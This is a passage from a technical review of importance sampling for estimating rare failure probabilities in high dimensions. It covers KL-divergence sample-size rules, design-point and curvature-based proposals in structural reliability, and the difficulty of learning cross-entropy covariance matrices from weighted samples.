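On that scale the match improves with dimension, because D grows in proportion to d and the fluctuations only in proportion to √d. At d = 100,000, D is 853 with fluctuations of about 39, and the second moment is exp(1,529). The KL rule is then far more accurate than the second-moment rule, but exp(853) draws are still infeasible.

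### Telling from the draws whether n is large enough

When analysts don't know D or the second moment, they usually estimate the estimator's variance from the sampled weights and stop sampling when the estimate is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this stopping rule cannot work in general. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size that depends only on ε at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε, however badly g matches f.

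The sample size in the theorem can be astronomically large, but the check also fails in ordinary studies. In one of their examples, the target is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the proposal uses a fair coin. Here exp(D) is about 3,700 and the second moment is 2.8 million, both close to the values for the wide Gaussian. As the sample grew from one draw to a million, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small, even at sizes where the estimate was badly wrong, because a sample without any large weights gives no sign that they exist.

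They suggest averaging the largest normalised weight over several repetitions of the study instead, and accepting n once this average falls below, say, 0.01. They tested this on Donald Knuth's problem of random walks on a 10-by-10 grid that never revisit a point. The average largest weight was above 0.2 with 1,000 draws and negligible with 100,000. They prove that this average must become small if the estimate converges, but it can also be small when the estimate has not converged, as in their million-point example. When estimating a failure probability, the weight to check is v.

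### The exact condition for a failure probability

Chatterjee and Diaconis left open what happens when log n is within a few fluctuations of D. Beh and colleagues settled this in November 2026. They consider a sequence of problems in which the dimension, both distributions, the failure region and the sample size may all change, and they call p̂ consistent if p̂/p tends to 1. They prove that p̂ is consistent if and only if v(Y)/n tends to zero in probability, where Y is a failure drawn from f rather than g. This means that nearly all the failures that occur in use must have failure-restricted weights much smaller than the number of draws.

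Since v averages 1 under g, a sample of n draws contains on average at most one failure whose weight exceeds n. If such failures make up a substantial share of p, the estimate depends on whether the sample happens to include one. If, for every fixed fraction of n, the failures whose weight exceeds it make up a negligible share of p, then p̂/p is a sum of many small terms and settles near 1. The formal proof starts from a classical limit theorem for sums of small independent terms, and Beh and colleagues show that the theorem's three conditions all reduce to this negligible-share condition.

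With plain Monte Carlo, every failure has v = 1/p, so the condition is that np tends to infinity. For other proposals, the condition determines how far above exp(D) the sample size must be, with D now measured from f conditioned on failure. If the fluctuations of log v have no upper limit, as when they are roughly normal, no fixed number of standard deviations is enough. The theorem also covers general reweighting when A is the whole input space. In the wide Gaussian example, a sample size one standard deviation above exp(D), about 245,000 draws, leaves 16% of f with weights above n. Two standard deviations, or 12 million draws, leaves 2%.

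Two further results hold without any assumption about the fluctuations. A proposal with divergence D produces failures with probability at least exp(−D). If D stays bounded along the sequence of problems, p̂ is consistent as long as the sample size tends to infinity, however slowly.

The flat boundary shows how much better this can be than plain Monte Carlo. The second-moment rule excludes the best Gaussian proposal, the one fitted to the mean and covariance of the failures, because its second moment is infinite. Yet Beh and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from f conditioned on failure to this proposal tends to ½ log(2π/e), or about 0.42, as the boundary moves outwards and p tends to zero. At distance 4.5, the divergence is 0.38. The limit is 0.42 because failures overshoot a distant boundary by an approximately exponential amount, and 0.42 is the divergence from an exponential distribution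 to the Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

Plain Monte Carlo needs many more than 1/p draws, while the number needed with this proposal does not grow as p shrinks. In the running example, only about one failure in 220 has a failure-restricted weight above 100. A hundred draws typically give p to within about 10%, whereas the proposal of unit width centred on the design point needs about 510 draws for the same accuracy. The infinite second moment comes from failures so far past the boundary that they contribute almost nothing to p.

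All this assumes that the analyst knows the right direction, mean and variance, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them from earlier draws. Beh and colleagues leave open whether failure regions of other shapes allow a similar improvement.

They also doubt that consistency is enough. At distance 4.5, the failure-restricted weight under the best Gaussian has finite moments only up to about order 1.04, and this limit moves closer to 1 as the boundary recedes. Under plain Monte Carlo, the weight is bounded, so all its moments are finite. They therefore conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster when n is large enough for both methods to work. Its error falls as 1/√n, while the error of the fitted Gaussian falls more and more slowly because each tenfold increase in draws reaches only slightly further past the boundary. For a failure probability of 3.4 in a million, a rough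 calculation suggests that plain Monte Carlo would match the fitted Gaussian after about 30 trillion runs, when both estimates are accurate to about 0.01%.

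## What did structural engineers find on problems with many random variables?

In earthquake engineering, the number of random inputs grows with the length of the simulated load. Engineers often model ground motion as white noise, which takes an independent normal value at every time step, so thirty seconds of shaking at 50 steps per second has 1,500 inputs. *On the Solution of First Excursion Problems by Simulation* (Au, 2001) studies the probability that a structure's response exceeds a set limit at any time during such a load. Engineers call this the first-excursion problem.

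Importance sampling reached structural engineering in 1983, according to *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (Vořechovský, 2022). One version centred the proposal on the design point, assuming that a small neighbourhood of this point contains most of the failure probability. This assumption comes from an approximation that becomes exact as failures grow rarer while the number of inputs stays fixed. The approximation gives little indication of whether the assumption holds with 1,500 inputs and a failure probability of a few in a million.

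### How far the covariance may differ from the identity

Au and Beck (2002), in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, investigated when importance sampling still works with many standard Gaussian inputs. They call a proposal applicable in high dimensions if the relative variance of the estimate, at a fixed number of draws, stays bounded as the number of inputs d grows. This is equivalent to the second moment of v, the failure-restricted weight, staying bounded.

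Relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence, gives a quick way to rule proposals out. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of the divergence never exceeds the second moment of v, so

relative variance per draw ≥ exp(D) − 1,

where D is the KL divergence from f conditioned on failure to the proposal. If D grows without limit as inputs are added, so does the variance.

Au and Beck conclude that proposals centred on design points are applicable if the covariance matrix at each design point "does not deviate significantly from the identity matrix". For a flat failure boundary, the width formula gives a precise version of this condition. A fixed number of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues may take any value above one half, but the squared differences between the remaining eigenvalues and 1 must have a finite sum.

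With the flat boundary at 4.5 and a proposal centred on the design point, doubling the proposal's standard deviation in ten irrelevant directions multiplies the second moment by 62. The number of runs needed for a 10% error rises from 510 to about 38,000, still far below the 29 million needed with plain Monte Carlo. Doubling the standard deviation in 1,000 such directions multiplies the second moment by about 10¹⁷⁹.

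With several design points, the analyst can sample from a mixture of unit-covariance Gaussians, one centred on each. Suppose the failure regions are equally likely, rarely overlap, and each lie behind a flat boundary at distance 4.5. An equal mixture then has a second moment of at most about 6.1, the same as for a single region. Each component supplies only a fraction of the sample, but its region contributes only that fraction of p. Adding inputs that do not affect failure does not change the second moment, because every component leaves them distributed as in f.

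### Why random pre-samples fail

Engineers can also build a proposal without searching for design points, by first generating some failing inputs, called pre-samples, and placing a Gaussian, called a kernel, on each. In low dimensions, the kernels overlap and cover the important part of the failure region. Au and Beck find that such proposals are generally not applicable in high dimensions.

The irrelevant directions cause the weight degeneracy. A pre-sample has a random standard normal value in each of them, so a kernel centred on it is off-centre by that value in each direction. A unit-width kernel adds on average 1/2 to the KL divergence for each irrelevant direction. The best width for a single kernel, a standard deviation of √2, lowers this to ½ log 2, or 0.35. With 1,000 inputs, the total is about 350. Adding kernels reduces the divergence slowly, because a new failing input is almost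 equally far from all of them. A thousand kernels at their best width still leave a divergence of about 290, which means importance sampling would need roughly exp(290), or 10¹²⁶, draws.

The divergence itself grows with the dimension d, so this result does not depend on judging proposals by the variance of their weights. That criterion does exclude some proposals that work well. One example is the Gaussian fitted to the mean and covariance of the failures, which is excluded because its weights have infinite variance.

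### Linear structures under white noise

Engineers had by then obtained a strong positive result on a problem with a very large number of inputs. In *First Excursion Probabilities for Linear Systems by Very Efficient Importance Sampling*, Au and Beck (2001) considered structures whose response is proportional to the load. The response at any instant is then a weighted sum of the random inputs up to that instant. The weights are given by the structure's impulse response function, which describes its reaction to a single brief push.

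Au and Beck define an elementary failure region as the set of inputs that push a particular response past its limit at a particular instant. In a linear structure, each response is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the region has a flat boundary. Its design point lies in the direction of the vector of weights, at a distance from the origin equal to the limit divided by the vector's length. The direction and distance can both be calculated from the impulse response without a search. The structure fails if the input falls in at least one elementary region, so the full failure region is the union of all of them.

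This union causes the difficulty because many neighbouring design points matter besides the nearest one. In a well-damped structure, the design points for two instants many seconds apart are nearly perpendicular, because different parts of the load cause the two failures. A Gaussian centred on one would hardly ever produce the other failure, so the estimate would usually be too low.

Au and Beck's proposal gives every elementary region its own component. To produce one draw, the analyst:

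1. picks a region with probability proportional to its own failure probability, which is known exactly;
2. draws all the inputs from f;
3. replaces the component along that region's design point with a normal value conditioned to lie beyond the boundary;
4. simulates the structure and counts the elementary regions that contain the input, K.

Every draw from the proposal lands in the failure region, and each component of the proposal changes the input density f in only one direction. If S is the sum of the probabilities of all the elementary regions, and K(x) is the number of those regions that contain x, then the proposal density is f(x) · K(x)/S and the importance weight is S/K(x). Every draw lies in at least one region, so no weight can exceed S, whatever the number of inputs.

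The second moment has a simple form:

second moment of v = (average of K among failures) × (average of 1/K among failures).

The product equals 1 if every failure has the same K and rises as K becomes more variable. If the response is smooth and the limit is high, the time spent past the limit in a single excursion roughly follows a Rayleigh distribution. The product is then π/2, or about 1.57, and 57 runs give p to within 10%. Halving the time step doubles the number of inputs and roughly doubles K, but leaves the product almost unchanged. A lightly damped structure can swing past its limit several times in a row, which makes K more variable and requires more runs.

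Au and Beck describe the efficiency in their numerical examples as "remarkable". But the method relies on the structure responding linearly. If the structure yields or cracks, the elementary regions no longer have flat boundaries and the impulse response no longer gives their design points.

### Where the failures lie

In *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008) use the geometry of Gaussian space to explain how several reliability methods behave. Nearly all draws from f fall in a thin shell with a radius of about √d, or 31.6 in 1,000 dimensions. A design point at distance 4.5 is much closer to the origin than the shell, in a region where draws from f almost never land.

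The failures lie in the shell too. With the flat boundary, their first coordinate averages 4.7 and the other 999 are standard normal, so a typical failure is about 32 from the origin and 31.6 from the design point. Fewer than one failure in 10²⁰ is within 25 of the design point. The design point has the highest density of any failure, but the region around it has so little volume that it contributes almost none of the failure probability. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) notes, however, that the neighbourhood of the design point often contributes much of the failure probability, particularly when there are few inputs.

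Vořechovský's method samples only from a ring outside the ball around the origin in which no failure occurs. With two inputs, a ball of radius 4.5 holds 99.996% of the probability, so excluding it saves almost all the work, but with 1,000 inputs the same ball holds practically none of the probability, and excluding it saves almost nothing.

When the boundary is flat, the distance between the design point and the failures does not make importance sampling less effective. A unit-covariance Gaussian centred on the design point produces draws about 31.6 from that point and 31.9 from the origin, so they fall in the same part of the shell as the failures. The design point gives the right value for the one coordinate that determines failure, and the proposal does not need to produce inputs near that point. A proposal concentrated in a small ball around the design point would miss almost all the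 failures.

*Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* describes the same geometry as a shell and an equatorial slab. For any direction chosen in advance, most inputs lie close to the plane through the origin perpendicular to that direction. The flat boundary at 4.5 cuts off a cap of the shell that begins only about 8 degrees from that plane.

### What a curved boundary changes

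A curved boundary can be in a very different place by the time it reaches the shell. Suppose it still passes through the design point at 4.5, but bends towards the origin with a radius of curvature of 200 in every direction. The system fails when

x₁ ≥ 4.5 − R/400, where R = x₂² + … + x_d².

This surface is almost flat near the design point, which remains the failure point nearest the origin. With 1,000 input variables, R is close to 999 for nearly every input drawn from f, so the boundary's first coordinate is only about 2.0 where the inputs lie. The failure probability is 2.3%, compared with 3.4 in a million for the flat boundary.

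The cost of importance sampling follows from the same integrals as before. Let Z be a standard normal variable independent of R. Then p is the probability that Z + R/400 is at least 4.5, and for the unit-covariance Gaussian centred on the design point,

second moment of v = exp(20.25) · P(Z + R/400 ≥ 9)/p²

= (6.23 × 10⁸) · (5.19 × 10⁻¹¹)/(0.0233)² ≈ 60.

That means 5,900 runs for a 10% error, more than the 4,200 that plain Monte Carlo needs. Over 99% of the proposal's draws fail, but most of them land far past the point of failure. Failures in actual use have a first coordinate just above 2, where a Gaussian centred at 4.5 places few draws.

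If the boundary instead bends away from the origin, it has moved out to about 7 where it meets the shell, and p falls to 1.8 in a trillion. The design-point proposal then needs about 30,000 runs, which is sixty times as many as for the flat boundary but still nearly two billion times fewer than plain Monte Carlo needs.

Engineers often estimate p directly from the design point, without sampling. The first-order reliability method (FORM) treats the boundary as flat, so it gives 3.4 in a million in all these cases. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry* concludes that FORM may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems but cannot reveal how accurate it is. The second-order method (SORM) adds a correction for curvature:

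p ≈ exp(−b²/2)/(b√(2π)) · Π(1 + bκᵢ)^(−1/2),

where b is the distance to the design point and κᵢ are the curvatures of the boundary, positive where it bends away from the origin. At d = 100 with the boundary bending inwards, SORM gives 11.0 in a million, and the true value is 10.7. At d = 1,000 it gives 31% instead of 2.3%. With the outward bend, it is about thirty times too high.

Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, build a proposal called GeoIS from the second-order approximation. GeoIS draws the coordinates along the boundary from a Gaussian whose covariance depends on the curvature, then moves the point past the approximate boundary by an exponentially distributed distance with mean 1/b. *Asymptotic analysis of rare events in high dimensions* (2025) also uses independent Gaussian and exponential variables to sample approximately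 from the failures. Because the true boundary is rarely an exact quadratic surface, GeoIS places a fraction of its draws on the other side of the approximate boundary, so that the proposal covers failures the approximation misses and the estimate stays unbiased.

| Boundary | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Unit-covariance Gaussian at the design point | GeoIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, any d | 3.4 in a million | 29 million | 510 | 12 |
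| Bends towards the origin, d = 100 | 11 in a million | 9.3 million | 500 | 11 |
| Bends towards the origin, d = 1,000 | 2.3% | 4,200 | 5,900 | 80 |
| Bends away from the origin, d = 100 | 1.0 in a million | 96 million | 590 | 13 |
| Bends away from the origin, d = 1,000 | 1.8 in a trillion | 57 trillion | 30,000 | 40 |

*Runs needed for a 10% relative error (root mean square). The radius of curvature is 200 in every direction. GeoIS sends one draw in ten to the other side of the approximate boundary.*

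With 1,000 inputs, SORM's estimate of p is off by a factor of 13 or 30, yet GeoIS needs at most 80 runs. An error in the approximation biases SORM directly, whereas the weights in GeoIS correct for it, which adds some variance. These run counts exclude the computation needed to find the design point and the curvatures. A general boundary with 1,000 inputs has about half a million second derivatives at the design point. The example also favours GeoIS because the boundary is exactly quadratic.

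For other boundaries, Wang and colleagues prove that the squared relative error is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by the number of draws. The proof requires certain combinations of dimension, rarity and boundary shape to stay below fixed limits. For standard Gaussian inputs, the main combination is usually d/b times a bound on the boundary's third derivatives. In their experiments, which include a portfolio-loss model and a diffusion equation, GeoIS had much lower variance than fully Gaussian proposals, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. It also performed well with substantially more inputs than the theory covers.

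### Does importance sampling fail in high dimensions?

Katafygiotis and Zuev write that importance sampling "generally does not work in high dimensions", citing Au and Beck's 2002 paper, but that paper supports a narrower claim. It gives a condition under which design-point proposals work with any number of inputs, and its negative finding concerns proposals built from random pre-samples. Au and Beck's method for linear structures is itself importance sampling, and it works on problems with one input per time step.

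Katafygiotis and Zuev question the significance of the design point in strongly nonlinear problems. The curved boundary supports them, since the same design point occurs with failure probabilities of 2.3% and 1.8 in a trillion. They also conclude that choosing an appropriate fixed proposal is "practically impossible" for general high-dimensional nonlinear problems. A good fixed proposal may well exist, but it is hard to find. When the boundary bends towards the origin, a unit-covariance Gaussian centred at 2 instead of 4.5 needs only about 250 runs at d = 1,000. To choose that centre, the analyst has to know where the boundary meets the shell, which can't be determined from the design point or the slope of the boundary there.

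Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004) show in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* that procedures that perform well with few inputs may become impractical with very many, although some kinds of Monte Carlo simulation can handle high-dimensional problems. Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller (2010) found in *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities* that approximate methods may be unsuitable when a problem is both high-dimensional and nonlinear. Advanced simulation methods seem more appropriate for such problems, but in some extreme cases even simulation may not be applicable.

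## Can a good proposal be learned from samples in high dimension?

A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the failures can be an excellent proposal, but the analyst usually has to estimate both from sampled failures, and plain Monte Carlo almost never produces any. Adaptive importance sampling instead estimates them from failures drawn from an earlier proposal and weighted. These weights can also degenerate. If a few draws hold most of the weight, the next proposal fits those draws rather than the failure region.

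### The cross-entropy iteration

The cross-entropy method approaches the failure region in stages. It applies when the system's response is a number and the system fails if that number exceeds a threshold. Starting from f, each iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a sample from the current proposal and find the level that a fixed fraction of the responses exceed, typically 5% to 10%.
2. Weight every draw beyond that level by f divided by the current proposal.
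3. Compute the weighted mean and covariance of those draws.
4. Use the Gaussian with this mean and covariance as the next proposal.

When the level reaches the failure threshold, the analyst fits the last proposal, draws a fresh sample from it and estimates p.

For the flat boundary at 4.5 with a fraction of 10%, if each mean and covariance is exact, the levels are 1.28, 2.28, 3.03, 3.65 and 4.19, and the next one passes 4.5. Failures occur once in 294,000 draws under f, but each stage relies only on events that occur at least once in ten draws from its own proposal.

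Learning a proposal from samples works well when there are few inputs. Beh, Morio and Simatos (2025), in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, put the limit at about ten inputs, beyond which the method quickly gets worse. They attribute this decline to the covariance estimate.

### Counting the parameters

A Gaussian proposal for d inputs has d means and d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances. There are 5,050 variances and covariances for 100 inputs and 500,500 for 1,000 inputs.

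Suppose the analyst has n actual failures, all with equal weight. Each estimated parameter then adds about 1/(2n) to the KL divergence from f conditioned on failure to the proposal, so the covariance matrix, with its d(d + 1)/2 parameters, adds about d(d + 1)/(4n). With 500 failures and 100 inputs, a typical covariance entry is wrong by only 0.045, but the errors add up to a divergence of about 5. The true divergence is somewhat higher, because the approximation requires n to be much larger than d.

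El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2024), in *Optimal projection for parametric importance sampling in high dimensions*, ran this experiment on a flat boundary at distance 3. Estimating the covariance from 500 failures raised the divergence D by 7.3, which multiplies exp(D) by about 1,500. With 2,000 final draws, the standard deviation of the estimates of p was 149% of p using the estimated covariance and 2.6% using the exact one.

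Most of the 5,050 numbers did not need estimating. In any direction irrelevant to failure, the failures have the same variance as f, which is 1. The value of fitting the covariance follows from a formula for the best Gaussian:

D = log(1/p) − ½|μ|² − ½ Σ (λ − 1 − log λ),

where D is the divergence that remains, μ is the mean of the failures and the λ's are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. For the boundary at 4.5, this is 12.59 − 11.07 − 1.14 = 0.38. Moving the centre removes 11.07 of the original divergence. Fitting the variance removes another 1.14, all of it from one direction. Estimating a full covariance matrix for 1,000 inputs from 10,000 failures would add at least 25, so the analyst would do far better to leave the covariance at the identity.

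### How large must the learning sample be?

Beh and colleagues, in *Insight from the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, prove that the learning sample need not grow exponentially with d, even under a strict criterion for the learned proposal. The criterion requires that, for any final sample size that tends to infinity, however slowly, p̂/p tends to 1 and the largest normalised ordinary weight tends to zero. They assume standard Gaussian inputs and a failure probability that stays above some positive value as d grows.

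| Learned proposal | Draws used for learning | Learning sample that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with full covariance | Actual failures | Grows faster than d² |
| Gaussian with r fitted variances, identity elsewhere | Actual failures | Grows faster than rd |
| Gaussian from any fixed cross-entropy iteration | Weighted draws from the previous proposal | Grows faster than some power of d |

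The d² scaling agrees with the count above, since d(d + 1)/(4n) stays bounded only if n grows at least as fast as d². Beh and colleagues also give evidence that a smaller sample is not enough. If the learning draws come from the best Gaussian, the average divergence from f to the fitted proposal grows without limit whenever n is much smaller than d² but much larger than d. When only a few variances are fitted, the d means are the main remaining source of error. The proof for this case requires the analyst to choose the r directions independently of the failures used to fit the variances, but existing algorithms don't choose them that way.

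The cross-entropy result is much weaker. Beh and colleagues prove that some power of d draws is enough, but they don't establish the exponent. From their argument, it appears to be 8 · max(1, 1/λ − 1), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of any covariance matrix fitted so far. Even the smallest possible value, 8, means 10¹⁶ draws for 100 inputs. In the running example, the first fitted variance is 0.17, which gives an exponent of about 39. The method may need far fewer draws, but such a polynomial bound is no evidence that the number is practical.

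The assumption about p suits problems in which more inputs mean a finer description of the same system. If an engineer represents the random stiffness of a steel plate with more and more terms, the failure probability converges to the plate's true value. The assumption helps because D cannot be negative, so its formula limits |μ|² to at most 2 log(1/p) and each eigenvalue to a range that depends only on p. At p = 3.4 in a million, the mean of the failures is at most 5.02 from the origin.

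These limits disappear as p tends to zero. Beh and colleagues prove that the divergence to the best Gaussian, either from f or from f conditioned on failure, then becomes unbounded. For the flat boundary, only the divergence from f grows, and p̂ still converges if the analyst knows the best Gaussian, by the 2026 consistency theorem of Beh and colleagues. But when d grows and p shrinks together, nobody knows in general how many draws it takes to learn the best Gaussian's parameters. The phase-transition paper calls the case of vanishing p "essentially unknown".

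Some evidence comes from problems where d is fixed and p shrinks. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, simulated a pair of stochastic equations with 2,000 time steps and 4,000 Gaussian inputs. They reduced the noise until the failure probability fell from 19% to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. One of their methods, a cross-entropy scheme, adjusted the proposal only within an eight-dimensional subspace, using 50,000 simulated paths for learning and another 50,000 for the estimate. Its relative error levelled off as p shrank, while the error kept growing for a proposal that was only shifted to the design point.

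The subspace scheme occasionally had a far larger error, so Li and colleagues plotted the median of 20 repetitions. Its success also depended on eight directions that came from an analysis of the most likely failure rather than from the samples. The samples had to determine at most eight means and 36 variances and covariances.

### How one heavy draw spoils the covariance

The d² result applies to equally weighted failures, but cross-entropy uses weighted draws. The weighted covariance estimate is an average of v · (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over n draws, where v is the failure-restricted weight. With d inputs, a draw is about √d from the mean. A single draw of weight v therefore adds about v · d/n to the estimated variance in its own direction, where the true variance is usually close to 1.

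The estimate can therefore be accurate only if n/d is much larger than the largest weight. Beh and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient. The relative error of the covariance matrix tends to zero if n/d outgrows the largest weight, and it grows without limit if the largest weight outgrows n/d. They call this a phase transition. The theorem assumes that failure depends on a bounded number of directions, that the proposal's covariance differs from the identity in a bounded number of directions, and again that p stays away from zero.

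The largest weight depends on λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the proposal that produced the draws. Suppose the proposal has variance λ in a direction irrelevant to failure. A draw that lies z standard deviations out in this direction has a weight proportional to exp((1 − λ)z²/2). Among n draws, the largest z²/2 is about log n, so the largest weight is about n^(1−λ). That is smaller than n/d only if

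n > d^(1/λ).

With 100 inputs, this means 10,000 draws for λ = 0.5, 100 million for λ = 0.25 and 10²⁰ for λ = 0.1.

The requirement can be milder if the narrow direction determines failure. Beh and colleagues construct failure regions for which the threshold is d raised to any chosen power between 1 and 1/λ. But for a flat boundary and a proposal centred on the origin, the full power 1/λ is necessary even when the proposal is narrow only in the direction that determines failure.

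The problem these growth rates describe also appears at ordinary sample sizes. In the second iteration of the running example, the proposal has mean 1.76 and variance 0.17 in the failure direction, and the level is 2.28. With 100 inputs and 10,000 draws, the largest failure-restricted weight is typically about 200. That one draw adds about 2 to an estimated variance that should be 1. With a hundred times as many draws, the error would still be about 0.4.

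The error then carries over to the next iteration, whose proposal has the wrong shape. Even an accurate fit does not solve the problem, because the failures have a small variance in the directions that matter. Beh and colleagues report a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.0075 for the ideal covariance matrix in their experiments. Estimating the next covariance from a proposal's draws becomes harder as the proposal approaches this ideal.

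### Which directions should the analyst fit?

A simple remedy is to fit the variance in one or a few directions and leave the covariance at the identity in all the others. El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2020), in *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation*, use only the direction of the estimated mean. This takes no extra simulations, since the cross-entropy method already computes the mean. An alternative is the estimated covariance's eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

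Beh and colleagues compared the two in the phase-transition paper, using 2,000 final draws and 200 repetitions for each of these problems:

| Failure criterion | Inputs | p | Learning draws per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 |
| Quadratic | 334 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5,000 |
| Large loss on a loan portfolio | 334 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5,000 |

With a full covariance matrix, the standard cross-entropy method did not converge on the quadratic and portfolio problems, and most runs on the linear problem diverged after the third iteration. Fitting the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue did little better, with relative errors close to 100%. Fitting the mean direction gave satisfactory estimates for the linear and portfolio problems and substantially improved those for the quadratic problem, which remained difficult.

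They repeated the comparison with improved cross-entropy, which replaces the sharp failure indicator with a smooth function. The mean direction again did better on the quadratic and portfolio problems. On the linear problem, the two choices had similar median errors, and the eigenvector's errors varied slightly less. In every case, the smallest eigenvalue was larger for the better method's proposals, as the theory predicts.

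If failure depends on only a few directions, the mean of the failures lies in the space those directions span, so using the mean direction changes the proposal in a relevant direction. The mean is also easier to estimate than the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, because it has only d components, while the eigenvector depends on all d(d + 1)/2 entries of the covariance matrix. When the covariance estimate is noisy, that eigenvector tends to point in a direction where the variance looks small by chance. Even with 500 equally weighted draws from a standard Gaussian with 100 inputs, the smallest estimated eigenvalue is about 0.3, although every true eigenvalue is 1. Using that eigenvector makes the proposal too narrow, and the next covariance estimate gets worse.

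El Masri and colleagues (2024) removed this feedback by learning from 500 actual failures. They prove that the best directions to fit are then the eigenvectors of the true covariance with the largest values of λ − 1 − log λ, the quantity in the formula for D. This function is flat near λ = 1, so directions whose variance λ is almost 1 add very little to D. Their experiments had 100 inputs, 2,000 final draws and 500 repetitions.

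| Proposal | Flat boundary | Symmetric quadratic boundary | Portfolio loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, exact covariance | 2.6% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Gaussian, full estimated covariance | 149% | 396% | 370% |
| Gaussian, estimated eigenvectors | 9.4% | 8.5% | 15% |
| Gaussian, estimated mean direction | 5.1% | 30% | 9.6% |
| Von Mises–Fisher–Nakagami | 4.5% | 32% | 6.5% |

*Standard deviation of the estimate, relative to p. The failure probabilities are between 1.3 and 1.9 in a thousand.*

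The mean direction does badly on the quadratic problem because the problem is symmetric. Failures require two of the inputs to be close to zero, so the variances of those inputs are only 0.009 and 0.008. Each is equally likely to be positive or negative, so neither affects the mean. The mean points along a third input, whose variance is 0.28, and fitting that variance gains little.

El Masri and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the mean direction. Among proposals centred on the mean of the failures with the variance adjusted in one direction, the divergence from f is smallest when that direction is the mean. The theorem doesn't support their choice of variance, however. Its optimal variance is 1 + |μ|², which would be about 23 in the running example, while their algorithm uses the variance of the failures, about 0.04.

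The experiments test which proposals can be learned, but not whether learning them saves computation. El Masri and colleagues did not count the several hundred thousand model runs used to find 500 failures by rejection sampling. Plain Monte Carlo with that many runs would already estimate p to within about 4.5%.

For the flat boundary, they also took the failures from a random walk, a Markov chain that needs much less computation but whose successive points are correlated. The error rose to 18% when projecting onto the eigenvector and 25% when projecting onto the mean direction. With a full covariance matrix, the average estimate was 99% too low.

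### Finding the directions from gradients

In 2021, Uribe and colleagues proposed a different way to choose the directions. They replace the failure indicator with a smooth function and compute the gradient of its logarithm, which points in the direction where the likelihood of failure increases fastest. They then average the outer product of this gradient with itself over the failures, and the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix span the failure-informed subspace. The cross-entropy step fits a Gaussian inside this subspace and keeps f in the remaining directions.

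For a flat boundary, every gradient has the same direction, so one gradient is enough to find that direction without sampling error. This helps explain why the method beat the projections of El Masri and colleagues wherever gradients were available without extra computation. But many simulators don't provide gradients, and the portfolio loss has none because it counts defaults.

In *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method*, Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026) estimate the gradients from existing model runs. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between the runs, and differentiate it. They then rotate the inputs to line up with the most important directions, refit the Gaussian process to the same runs, and repeat.

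The scheme also limits how far the target moves at each step by choosing the next smoothed failure region so that the weights' standard deviation is about 1.5 times their mean. The second moment is then 3.25 times the squared mean, so 100 draws have an ESS of about 31. However, the scheme estimates this spread from the sampled weights, which is an unreliable check.

On a quadratic problem with 100 inputs and p = 6.6 in a million, the method used 978 model runs on average. Its root-mean-square relative error was 18% over 100 repetitions. Sequential importance sampling, which uses Markov chains to move a set of draws towards the failure region, used 24,000 runs and had an error of 34%.

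The learned subspace compares less favourably with a design-point proposal. Breaz and colleagues found the design point in 202 runs, and 2,500 further draws gave an error of 9%. A quarter of those draws would give an error of about 18%, for a total of roughly 830 runs including the search. The learned subspace therefore did not reduce the number of runs on this problem, which has a single design point that can be found in few runs.

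In a problem with 869 inputs describing the random stiffness of a steel plate, the search for the design point alone took 9,571 runs. The method of Breaz and colleagues needed 3,281 runs on average, and its estimates varied by 9% over 15 repetitions. Sequential importance sampling took 14,000 runs, and its estimates varied by 68%. The plate's true failure probability is unknown, so the 9% measures only how repeatable the estimate is. The two sampling methods gave 3.5 and 4.4 in 100 million, while earlier studies of what should be the same problem reported about 4 in a million. Breaz and colleagues suspect that a difference between the simulators explains the gap.

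They also prove a bound on the error from smoothing and dimension reduction:

(√p − √p̃)² ≤ A + B,

where p̃ is the failure probability under the best approximation that varies only within the chosen subspace. A depends on how much of f's probability lies close to the failure boundary, and it shrinks as the smoothing becomes narrower. B is proportional to the smoothed failure probability times the sum of the eigenvalues of the discarded directions. The effect of discarding directions therefore scales with p, but A has to be made small compared with p by narrowing the smoothing. For the flat boundary at 4.5, a guarantee of 10% would need a smoothing width of about 0.0004, whereas failures overshoot the boundary by 0.2 on average.

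The bound shows that a good low-dimensional approximation exists, but it does not cover a Gaussian fitted to a finite sample. The phase transition concerns whether weighted draws are enough to find such an approximation. Breaz and colleagues also say they have no experiments on problems with five or more important directions.

### Proposals of other shapes

The von Mises–Fisher–Nakagami density in the table describes an input by its direction and its distance from the origin. The directions cluster around one mean direction, and a separate two-parameter distribution describes the distance. The family can reproduce f exactly and has d + 3 parameters, or 103 for 100 inputs, compared with 5,150 for a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix.

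Its weakness is that it treats all directions perpendicular to the mean alike. It did well on the flat boundary and the portfolio, but on the symmetric quadratic problem it could not be narrow in only the two inputs that have to be small. In 2019, Papaioannou, Geyer and Straub proposed mixtures of these densities, which can cover several failure regions. El Masri and colleagues tested only a single density.

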